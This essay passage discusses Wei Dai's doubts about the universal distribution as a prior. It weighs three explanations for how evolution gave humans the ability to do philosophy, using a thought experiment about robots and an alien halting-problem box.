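Dai continued to treat the universal distribution as useful but incomplete. *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007) discusses the distribution (UD) combined with an assumption about how to reason as one observer among many (ASSA). Dai called this combination a stepping stone towards a more general rationality, but worried that people would program it into an AI, which would then never accept uncomputable phenomena. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, quotes Demski as similarly rejecting the distribution because it assumes a computable universe.

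These doubts are hard to reconcile with Dai's suggestion that people might resemble the surviving robots. If evolution gave people the universal distribution, they should be no more able than the machine to take the aliens' claim seriously. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* raises the question more generally. Within a few centuries, people went from having no concept of probability to developing Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then found fault with both. Evolution doesn't select for abilities before they are useful, and Dai could not see how these abilities would have helped foragers and farmers.

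He offered three possible answers. Nearly all minds may be able to do philosophy, with the machine in the story as a rare exception. Evolution may have produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or the ability may be rare and hard for evolution to produce, and people may have it by luck.

No robot can run the universal distribution exactly, so every actual survivor differs from the machine, which gives the first answer some support. But an approximation can be just as rigid, since every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence.

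The second answer seems more promising. A reasoner with limited time benefits from giving probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet settle, as in the market for claims about the digits of pi. To do this, it must be able to represent a statement without calculating whether it is true. The same ability would let it represent the statement "this box solves the halting problem" and give it some probability, although no program can solve the halting problem. Foragers could have evolved this ability without ever thinking about halting boxes, as long as they had to reason about things they couldn't fully work out.

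The third answer is hard to test. Anyone who asks why people can do philosophy belongs to a species that can do it, so humans' ability is weak evidence about how often evolution produces it.

A reader of the essay questioned whether anyone can discover that a prior is wrong, since a Bayesian's prior determines every change in its beliefs. On this view, a person who comes to believe in the aliens' box never had the universal prior, because their prior gave the box some chance from the beginning. Dai thought the error in the universal prior was probably an objective fact, and that a mind unable to see it was defective, but he admitted he didn't know how to tell.

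Selection would have done little to prevent people from having a broader prior of this kind. A robot that gave a little weight to uncomputable possibilities would forecast almost as well as one that used only the universal distribution, just as reserving a little weight for unfamiliar environments barely worsens a robot's predictions. The extra weight would not help the robot in a computable environment, but selection on forecasts alone would rarely eliminate the robot.
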